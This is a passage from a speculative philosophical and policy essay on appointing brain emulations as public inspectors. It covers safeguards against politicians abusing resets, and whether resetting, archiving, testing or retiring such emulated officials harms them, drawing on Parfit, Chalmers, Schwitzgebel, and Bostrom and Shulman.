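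They would also need a rule for what happens if they can't agree. If the old snapshot stayed in use, a minority that liked it could keep it forever by blocking every replacement. If the office closed, a minority that disliked inspections could end them the same way. A temporary human chief with full powers would avoid both outcomes and leave neither side much to gain from delay.

### Removing an official without an empty chair

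In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was demanding recordings of Nixon's conversations. The attorney general and his deputy refused to carry out the order and left office, and the public outcry damaged Nixon badly. If Cox had been an emulation, Nixon's staff could have kept him in office and restored him to the state in which he took the job, erasing his memory of what he had found.

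A minister who controlled resets could treat the chief inspector in the same way. If she were two weeks from charging his friend, he could claim that she showed signs of drift and have the operators reset her early. If she had grown used to doing him favours, he could postpone the reset, citing an urgent case. He could also choose which snapshot to load. If the inspectorate had kept 20 snapshots and her obedience to ministers were normally distributed across them, the most obedient would, on average, be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean.

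The chief inspector could not feel that a reset had happened, so the minister might reset her secretly. To detect this, she could give a judge a new random word every evening and repeat it to the judge the next morning. If the inspector didn't know the word, somebody had probably restored an earlier state. This would not stop operators who could read the word in her memory and plant it in the restored version. Shulman proposed running emulated treaty inspectors inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering, with every party able to examine what the inspectors saw and heard. A domestic court could use the same kind of protection.

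### Dates, judges and keys

The simplest safeguard is to fix the reset dates in law and let nobody change them. This would prevent the minister from removing the chief inspector early or keeping her late. He could still delay documents until the last week of her term and hope that her successor would take months to understand them. A fixed date would also leave a corrupt official in place until the next reset, even if she took her first bribe early in her term.

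The board could stop her in February without resetting her, by taking away her powers and pausing her program. Neither step would erase anything, and the operators could undo both if the accusation proved false. Emergency powers should therefore cover suspension only. A minister could still abuse a suspension, but everyone would see that the chief inspector was missing, as they did with Cox.

A judge could then decide whether to bring the reset forward, postpone it or let her return to work. The judge would need to hear from the chief inspector as well as the government. The American court that approves secret surveillance usually hears only the government's side, and it has rarely refused a request outright. The hearing and any appeal would have to finish before the reset, because afterwards she would not remember enough to complain. If the case took four weeks and she ran at five times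 human speed, she would experience 20 weeks of waiting, so pausing her between hearings would be kinder.

Judges can come under pressure too, so the inspectorate might divide the authority among five keyholders and require several of them to agree to any change of date. The keyholders could include a judge, an opposition politician and the head of the operators. The table shows what a minister could do if each keyholder independently had a 10 percent chance of being under his control.

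| Keys needed | Chance he can force a change | Chance he can block a needed change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five keys gives good protection against both dangers, but only if the keyholders are independent. If the minister appointed all five and one was loyal to the minister, several probably would be. The keyholders would also need physical control of the machines, since otherwise a technician with the right access could ignore them.

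These methods work best together. Scheduled resets would go ahead automatically unless three keyholders agreed to a change and a judge approved it. A different body would choose the snapshot, so that nobody could both end an official's run and choose the version that replaced it.

### Evidence after a reset

Even an honest reset on the proper date can destroy evidence. The chief inspector may have seen a minister's adviser leaving a laboratory in March and thought nothing of it. If the police learn two years later that the adviser was selling permits, the reset will have erased the only witness's memory of the visit.

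Archiving each predecessor would solve much of this problem if the operators encrypted her saved state and a court held the key. If the court restarted her as a witness, she would remember the visit as well as she did on her last day in office, whereas a human witness would have had two years to forget it or convince herself that it happened differently.

Lawyers with access to the archive could question one copy of her after another until they found the wording that produced the most useful answer, then use that wording when she testifies in court. The judge should limit the number of copies and let both sides see recordings of every interview. Investigators might also want to search the saved mind directly. That would expose her private life and the names of her informants along with the evidence, so a court would need much stronger grounds to allow it than to allow an interview.

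Treaty inspectors, who must not keep what they learn, could not use such an archive. If an inspector sent a short message accusing the host country of hiding a weapon, and the operators then reset her, the host could say she had lied, and nobody could question her about it. Joint teams would help, because an accusation that inspectors from several countries sent separately would be hard to dismiss, even if none of them could remember the site.

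### Blame and promises

Suppose an archive proves that the chief inspector took a bribe in June of last year, and her successor started from a snapshot that the operators saved before then. Some theories of personal identity would still treat the successor as the same person, but it seems unfair to punish her for a choice that she had not made when her own run began. English judges held in 1959, in the case of Guenther Podola, that a defendant who had forgotten the events could still stand trial for a killing. Her case differs from Podola's because he was there and later said he had lost his memory, while she never had the memory, having branched off before anyone offered the money.

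The board could still remove the successor without claiming that she is guilty. She has the same character as the woman who took the bribe, so the bribe is evidence about her too, and that can justify removing her. Similarly, if a crash reveals a design fault, regulators may ground every aircraft of that model, including those that have flown perfectly. The court could restart the predecessor from the archive and try her instead of the successor.

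Anyone the predecessor harmed should be able to claim compensation from the inspectorate. A laboratory she closed to please a competitor would have the same losses whether she retired, died or was reset to her snapshot.

A chief inspector's promises should bind her office, much as a company's contracts bind it after its directors leave. But if every promise bound her successors, a corrupt inspector could promise a friend that nobody would search his laboratory for 20 years. If her successors could ignore all her promises, few witnesses would trust her with anything important. The law could enforce only promises she had registered with a court, and the court could refuse to register any she had no authority to make.

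A register could also protect informants. If the chief inspector promised a technician that only the court would ever hold his name, her successor would not need to know it. The successor would send each report to the court before publishing it, and a judge would remove anything that might identify the technician.

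## Whether erasing an official's experience is a harm

A reset may wrong the chief inspector even if a judge approves it and honest operators carry it out on the proper date. Her run ends, and a woman with her name, character and childhood memories takes over, knowing nothing of the past year. The chief inspector may have forgotten a year, died, or suffered a loss somewhere between the two. Which of these happened affects how often an inspectorate may reset her, what it should do if she objects, and whether it may delete her afterwards.

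### Whether an emulation has experiences

If an emulated official has no conscious experience, resetting her probably doesn't harm her, but no existing instrument could settle whether she has any. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) contrasts biological theories of consciousness, under which only living things have experiences, with functionalist theories, under which any system with the right causal organisation has them. He favours the functionalist theories. In his main argument, surgeons replace a patient's brain with silicon, one neuron at a time. Each new part does exactly what the old one did, so the patient behaves as before and still says that she is conscious. If her consciousness vanished at a single replacement, a tiny change would have an enormous effect. If it faded slowly, she might end up seeing in black and white while sincerely describing colours. Chalmers finds both outcomes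 hard to believe, so he concludes that she would stay conscious throughout.

A defender of the biological theories could accept one of those strange outcomes. An appointments board can't easily do the same, since it trusts the chief inspector because she thinks and reacts as a particular woman would. Anders Sandberg, who published a paper on the ethics of brain emulation in 2014, says in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that people who doubt whether emulations feel anything should still treat them as if they do.

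### A year she cannot remember

The most reassuring view is that a reset is a kind of amnesia, a comparison Shulman credits to Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Deleting an emulation and replacing her with a copy from the night before might be no worse than forgetting a night of drinking, and people don't think a drinker who forgets the night has died.

Supporters of this view can appeal to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in the 1980s that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, not personal identity. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity means overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so an old man may be continuous with a boy whose days he has entirely forgotten. Parfit's best-known example is a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy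 elsewhere. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 percent that she dies. Among those who held a psychological theory of identity, the figures were 67 percent for survival and 22 percent for death.

Parfit's theory supports saving and reloading an emulation much better than it supports resetting one. The traveller steps out with all her memories up to the moment of departure. The chief inspector's successor has none from the past year, and nothing that happened in that year had shaped her mind when she started. Shulman points out that the survey asked only about a person's later "descendants" and not about "copy-siblings", who come from a common ancestor. Predecessor and successor are copy-siblings. A psychological chain can link them only by running back to the snapshot and then forward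 again, and such a chain would also link twelve copies working side by side. If that kind of link counted as survival, operators could delete one of the twelve without harming her, as long as the other eleven carried on.

Parfit discussed a closer case, in which a sleeping pill erases the memory of the last stretch of the evening. He observed that someone who has taken the pill and is still awake is on a psychological branch that will soon end. In some respects, her relation to the person who wakes up the next morning is like her relation to someone else.

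A better defence of the amnesia view is that the successor keeps so much. She loves the same people, wants the same things and remembers perhaps 50 years of the same life. If a human official lost a year of memory to a head injury, her family would be sorry about the loss but would still say that she had survived.

### A run with no future

In the online discussion of the scientist whose operators reset him every hour, one participant said the resets amounted to mass murder. The person who suggested the idea agreed that it was hideous, and would consider it only because everyone else's life was at stake.

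Murder is a strong word for a reset, because a healthy official is at her desk the next morning. The case for using it starts with the official as she is the evening before. Nobody will ever finish the thought she is having then, or remember having had it. If she learns that the operators will torture the restored version of her the next day, she may be horrified, but it is not clear that she should expect to feel the pain.

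A commenter in another online discussion, about Hanson's later work, explained why the forgotten party is a misleading comparison. Alcohol impairs the drinker's memory, but each state of her brain still develops from the one before. To do what a reset does, a drug would have to keep a complete copy of her earlier brain inside her skull, let her enjoy the party, and then put the copy in charge. Ordinary amnesia also leaves a good deal intact, including a kind of learning that a reset removes. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new conscious memories after brain surgery in 1953, still got better from day to day at tracing a star seen in a mirror.

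*Whole Brain Emulation*, a philosophical comparison of uploading methods, holds that a person persists mainly through "immanent causation", in which a thing's own earlier states produce its later ones. On this view, a run that operators start from a stored file would have a weak claim to continue anyone. It would certainly not continue the run it replaced, whose last year had no part in producing it.

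In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a conscious robot called Shriya, who dies in a parachuting accident. A week later, a new Shriya is restored from a five-month-old backup and feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. If somebody had installed the March copy in a second body straight away, there would plainly have been two Shriyas from March onwards, and the one who jumped would have died. Schwitzgebel notes that the original case differs only in the delay before installation. The operators could likewise have started the chief inspector's successor on the first day of the term and let both women live through the year. If deleting the predecessor in December would then have killed her, it is hard to see why starting the successor later would let the predecessor survive.

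Chalmers discusses a reply to a similar argument about uploading, based on the "closest-continuer" theory that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. On this theory, the successor would be the chief inspector only if the predecessor were no longer running. The problem is that the predecessor's survival would then depend on what happens to somebody else. If she were switched off, she could survive because a successor was running in another building.

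Chalmers leans towards thinking that people could survive uploading, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate before a scan that destroyed his brain. An inspectorate has at least as much reason to be unsure whether an official survives a reset, because a reset preserves less of the person than uploading does.

### Partial death

Sandberg told Live Science that emulations can have "partial deaths that do not seem as bad" as ordinary ones. Death is usually bad both because it may hurt and because it permanently stops a person's experience and identity. An emulation restored from a backup after dying loses only what happened since the backup.

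Schwitzgebel considers restoring a woman, Shriya, from backups of different ages. If the backup is five months old, the lost months are worth mourning, though the new Shriya can retake her knitting course. If it is ten years old, a woman of 35 comes back as she was at 25. If it dates from when she was five, a child comes back who will probably grow into somebody quite different, which is much more like death. He suggests that death may be a matter of degree, which ordinary terms such as "same person" describe badly.

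The harm of erasing a period depends on how much it meant to the official as well as how long it lasted. A chief inspector might lose little that she cared about if she spent a year checking seals, but much more if she fell in love and gave up her religion within a month. This is a problem for the scheme, because the more her time in office has changed her, the more the public gains from removing that drift and the more she loses.

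If survival doesn't come in degrees, there must be an exact age at which a backup becomes too old for the official to survive being reset to it. No particular day seems to make the difference between forgetting and dying. Some people may still object that either somebody tomorrow will be her or nobody will, and Chalmers calls the idea of partial survival counterintuitive.

### An hour, a year and thirty years

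The three views differ least on a reset after an hour. If a reset is amnesia, the loss is trivial. If it is a partial death, the loss is nearly trivial, because the successor shares almost everything the predecessor valued. The loss is serious only if every run is a separate life, and even then the person who dies has had no time to form plans that her successor won't carry on.

After a year, the predecessor has friends the successor has never met and opinions the successor doesn't hold. Somebody who thinks of the reset as amnesia would still call it a real injury and want a good reason for inflicting it. After thirty years, calling it amnesia is hardly a comfort. For a woman who started at 50 and now has the memories of an 80-year-old, the reset would erase her memory of more than a third of her life, which nobody would treat as a minor side effect if a doctor caused it.

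The views diverge more when the inspectorate adds up the resets over a long period. Suppose the loss from one reset after a term of *T* years is *T*<sup>*k*</sup>, so that a one-year term always counts as 1. In 30 subjective years there are 30/*T* resets, and the total loss is

30 × *T*<sup>*k* − 1</sup>

If every ending is equally bad, *k* is 0. If the loss is proportional to time, *k* is 1. If each year makes the ones before it more valuable, because friendships deepen and projects grow, *k* might be 2.

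| How the loss grows | Reset every hour | Reset every year | One reset after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every ending counts the same (*k* = 0) | about 263,000 | 30 | 1 |
| In proportion to time (*k* = 1) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Faster than time (*k* = 2) | 0.003 | 30 | 900 |

The numbers in different rows measure different things, so they can be compared only within a row. If each reset is a death, the inspectorate should make terms as long as it safely can, and hourly resets are monstrous. If the loss from a reset grows faster than the length of the term, short terms are kinder as well as safer. A board that doesn't know which view is right has some reason to avoid both very short and very long terms, though hourly terms are already impractical for most offices because of the time officials need to read in.

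Resetting an official doesn't undo what she experienced before the reset. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively suggests that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. A happy or miserable year still happened even if the operators later erase her memory of it, so an inspectorate cannot excuse treating her badly by making sure that she forgets.

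### Old consent and new refusal

The woman agreed to yearly resets before technicians scanned her, and every run remembers agreeing. Suppose that one December the chief inspector says she has changed her mind. She objects only to losing the year and is willing to give up her powers, so this is not the attempt to stay in office that the board feared.

Some people with bipolar disorder sign self-binding directives while they are well, asking doctors to treat them during a later episode even if they refuse at the time. Dutch law has recognised such documents since 2008. The chief inspector's agreement looks similar, since she also foresaw that her judgement might fail. But before following a directive, doctors have to find that the patient is ill in the way she described, whereas a scheduled reset goes ahead without anyone finding that the chief inspector has changed.

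The patient also recovers, and can then thank her doctors or tell them they were wrong and tear up the directive. The chief inspector who objected never gets that chance. Her successor will say she is content with the arrangement whatever happened before the reset, because she starts from a snapshot of a woman who had just agreed to it. The inspectorate could therefore force 30 resets and truthfully report that no chief inspector had complained about one afterwards.

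With dementia, the earlier self usually doesn't return. In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed to enjoy her days. He asked what doctors should do if, while she was well, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. Dworkin thought they should follow it, because people want pleasant experiences but also have "critical interests" in living the kind of life they think good, and Margo had decided about those while she still could.

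Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, disagreed. She argued that people who sign such documents may not foresee what their later lives will be like, and that the contented woman in front of the doctors has interests of her own. If the illness has changed her enough, the person who signed may even have been someone else, with no special right to decide for her.

Dresser's objections support a chief inspector who refuses a reset. Before the scan, the woman could not know whom she would meet in office or what she would come to care about. Dworkin's argument doesn't support a forced reset either. He gave authority to Margo's earlier decision because she could no longer make a new one of the same kind. The chief inspector still can, since she runs an inspectorate, understands what will happen to her and can explain why she objects. The board could argue that power has damaged her judgement, but it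 would have to show this, and a fixed date was meant to make such proof unnecessary.

Suppose an official agreed to be reset but now objects. Other people relied on her promise when they gave her the office, so they are entitled to take the office back, but it doesn't follow that they may erase her. Courts often make people pay for breaking a contract, but no court would order somebody to go through with an agreement to die, and doctors would not force a competent adult to take a drug that erased a year of her memory. An inspectorate can remove the official's powers on the agreed date, start a successor, and let her keep her memory of the year.

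A treaty inspector is a harder case because the rival country let her in on the condition that she would forget. Bostrom and Shulman describe a similar inspector who searches private computers and discards her memories after reporting any crime. If the treaty inspector changed her mind about forgetting after a day's work, two of the three views would treat the loss as small, and the host country would have a strong claim to insist on the erasure. If both governments trusted a joint guard, they could instead pause her under that guard until the secrets were out of date.

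### Whose consent it was

The person who agreed to the reset may not be the person who faces it. Hanson compared an upload considering making a copy to a parent considering having a child. If the scan left the original brain unharmed, only copies of the woman who signed the agreement would ever lose a year. She would be consenting on behalf of others who remembered signing it. If the scan destroyed her brain, she would have taken a different risk, which Live Science compares to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success.

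On each run's first morning, before she took up her powers, the operators could ask her again whether she accepted the reset. The first check would be useful, but repeating it would add little, because every run would start from the same state and nearly all would give the same answer. Asking test copies at the end of a simulated year would be more informative. If 40 out of 100 no longer accepted the reset, the board would know that her early consent was a poor guide to what she would want by the end of the year, and could choose somebody else.

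One participant in the online discussion said that he would volunteer for the scientist's job, but would want some short test runs first to get used to the idea. After each one, the man who remembered volunteering would find that an hour had passed and that he felt perfectly well. He would learn only what it is like to be a successor, because nobody could come back from the run that ended to tell him what that was like.

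### Officials who do not mind

Since many people would refuse, the board will look for someone who doesn't mind being erased. Her reasons for not minding matter. She may have believed for years that a copy with her character is all the survival anybody gets, or she may think, like a soldier, that the work is worth her life. In both cases she has considered what she is giving up, and a reset frustrates fewer of her wishes than it would for most people. Another participant in the discussion suggested looking for somebody enlightened in the Buddhist sense, who had already stopped believing in a permanent self.

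A candidate may also not mind being erased because she thinks her life is worth little. Schwitzgebel imagines that the restored Shriya becomes deeply depressed and kills herself, hoping that a version from before the depression will find a happier way to live. He asks whether this is suicide. A candidate who welcomed yearly erasure for similar reasons would need help, and the board should turn her down.

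Careful selection can therefore make consent more sincere, but that consent is weaker evidence than it seems that the arrangement is harmless. If a board interviews a thousand people and appoints the one who objects least, her agreement shows mainly that the board searched hard. The board then applies that one agreement to every copy and every term. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent is an unreliable safeguard where one unusually compliant individual can make enough copies to form "an enormous exploited underclass". A thousand inspectors who never asked for holidays, pay or a future might belong to such a class, even though each would say she was satisfied.

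Training is more worrying than selection. Shulman suggested that employers could test psychological methods on copies, then use them to make emulations more willing to sacrifice themselves. Bostrom and Shulman don't think it is generally wrong to give a newly designed mind particular motives, but they oppose making minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist. Unlike a newly designed mind, the chief inspector already had wishes of her own. If the board trained copies of her until one stopped objecting, the board would have largely produced that copy's consent.

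An official who is calm about being deleted also poses a practical problem, because the threat of deletion probably won't frighten her. Bostrom and Shulman observe that legal penalties assume people fear punishment, and that minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a group may not. The board may do better with an official who would be sorry to lose the year that a reset erases, but accepts the loss for a good reason.

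### Archiving the predecessor

Archiving an official's final state removes the permanence that makes death so bad. Supporters of cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope of reviving them, often say that a person is dead only when nobody could recover the information in her brain even in principle. By that standard, an archived chief inspector is alive, or at least not dead. Chalmers thinks it natural to compare reviving a preserved brain to waking from a long coma. Restarting the predecessor from her final state would preserve more than reviving a brain would, since no information would be missing.

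Storing a chief inspector's state is cheap compared with running her. For today's most advanced AI systems, Bostrom and Shulman recommend permanently saving the full state of each instance when it ends, and suggest that spending about 0.1 percent of the budget on this might be reasonable. At the earlier estimate of $70 million for a subjective year in office, that would be $70,000 a term. They also suggest that minds who accept restrictions for public safety may deserve compensation once the danger has passed. The inspector could have the same arrangement, with a legal right to be woken once her secrets had expired and computing had become cheaper.

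The right would be only as good as the institution that upheld it. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that a war, a budget cut or a hostile government destroyed the archive, a predecessor would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. If nobody ever opened the archive, she would be no better off than if she had been deleted. Schwitzgebel argues that somebody who deletes a person's backup has surely wronged her by putting her at risk, even if she never needs it, so a government that kept these archives would also have a duty to protect them.

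Some predecessors might still prefer deletion. Hanson warned that thieves who stole a single copy of an upload could make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. An archived chief inspector could not defend herself against such a theft or even know it was happening. Since she would bear the risk, the operators should ask her at the end of each term whether she wants to be archived. A court that wanted every predecessor available as a witness would need a strong reason to overrule her.

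### Letting her retire

Retiring her answers the objection that her run has no future. She also keeps her memories, and the inspectorate no longer has to force anything on her except the loss of her job, which human officials accept all the time. In effect, the inspectorate would be rotating copies of one woman through the office.

At present-day prices, forty subjective years of retirement would cost about $2.8 billion for each year of service. The inspectorate could spread the cost by running each retired inspector for only one day a month. She would not feel the pauses, but her friends would seem to age quickly. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the same retirement would cost about $2.8 million, and archiving her until then might be a sensible compromise.

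Retirement also creates a family problem. In Chalmers' example of an upload that leaves the original brain intact, it seems natural that the biological man keeps his house and friends and the digital copy doesn't. But two runs of the chief inspector are both digital, and each remembers buying the same house and marrying the same man. After 30 terms, there would be 30 retired runs and one still at work, all with those memories. The woman could settle the property in advance, for example by giving each run the salary she earned, but her husband would have to make his own decisions about the marriage.

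A retired chief inspector would still face some restrictions. She knows informants' names and could have great influence over her successor, so the inspectorate might limit whom she could speak to for years. That is a real loss of freedom, but human intelligence officers accept milder versions of it, and she would still be alive to negotiate the terms and object to them.

### Copies that exist only for tests

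The examiners may erase far more experience than the operators do. If they run a thousand copies through a simulated year before approving the snapshot, and then delete them, they erase a thousand years of experience. Resetting one chief inspector every year for 30 years erases only 30. An inspectorate that retired its officials generously instead of resetting them, but still deleted every test copy, would prevent only about 3 percent of the total loss.

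The tests can also be cruel. To find an official's weaknesses, examiners might frighten a copy of her, drug her, or let her believe that a friend had betrayed her. *AGI and Lock-in* includes some kinds of testing in its ethical warning about resetting human minds. Bostrom and Shulman list features of present-day AI training that would be extremely unethical if used on people, including deception and frequent killing and replacement. Testing copies of the official in these ways would be very close to using such methods on a person.

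An official's consent before the scan does little to justify experiments on her copies. Researchers may not do certain things even to willing volunteers. Sandberg regards it as an open question whether an emulation may volunteer for a painful or lethal experiment on the grounds that a backup will replace her, and he notes that ideas about acceptable risk have changed over time. A test copy who believes she is really in office also can't withdraw, because she doesn't know she is in an experiment.

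The flawed copies made during development raise a further problem. Carboncopies, a brain emulation organisation, lists discarding them among the field's ethical issues. Sandberg thinks early scans may produce brain-damaged emulations whom their makers have a duty to look after. Engineers might make many damaged versions of a chief inspector before they had one fit to appoint, and some of those versions might be suffering.

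Archiving a thousand test copies at $70,000 each would cost $70 million, about as much as one year of the chief inspector's service. Giving each of them 40 years of retirement would cost $2.8 trillion. The examiners could instead use fewer copies, since a hundred simulated years are enough to reveal a consistent bias, though not to rule out rare misconduct. They could also tell each copy the truth as soon as her test ended and ask what she wanted, and refuse to stage anything that a human candidate would need years to recover from.

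These limits would make the official less safe. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that developers who create AI systems deserving moral consideration will find it extremely hard to keep them from threatening humanity without mistreating them. The most obvious way to avoid this problem is not to create such systems. An inspectorate could similarly appoint a living human with good software, who could do the job without being copied or erased.

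### The people who knew her

A reset also takes something from people who never agreed to it. Suppose the chief inspector became close friends with a colleague in March, and in January she is reset to a state saved before they met. She has the same voice and makes the same jokes, but she doesn't know him. He may make friends with her again, and will know how, but she won't remember the night he told her about his divorce. Schwitzgebel thinks there is something to mourn even when Shriya loses only five months, and her partner Alaleh can only tell her what happened.

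The colleague's loss depends on what happens to the predecessor. If she retires, he can visit her, but if the operators archive her, he is more like someone whose friend is in a coma, and may spend years unsure whether to wait. The inspectorate should at least warn people who work closely with her that she will forget them, and let them say goodbye. It shouldn't let them veto the reset, because the people with the most to lose would include anyone she had been doing favours for.

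Old friends and relatives get the official back after each reset, but they have to keep telling her the news. If her father died during her third term and the operators always restored the original snapshot, the 27 copies serving the rest of a 30-term run would each learn of his death for the first time. If Bostrom and Shulman are right that repeated experiences add up, that counts as 27 bereavements rather than one. Her brother would have to decide every January whether to tell her himself or let her read it in the handover record.
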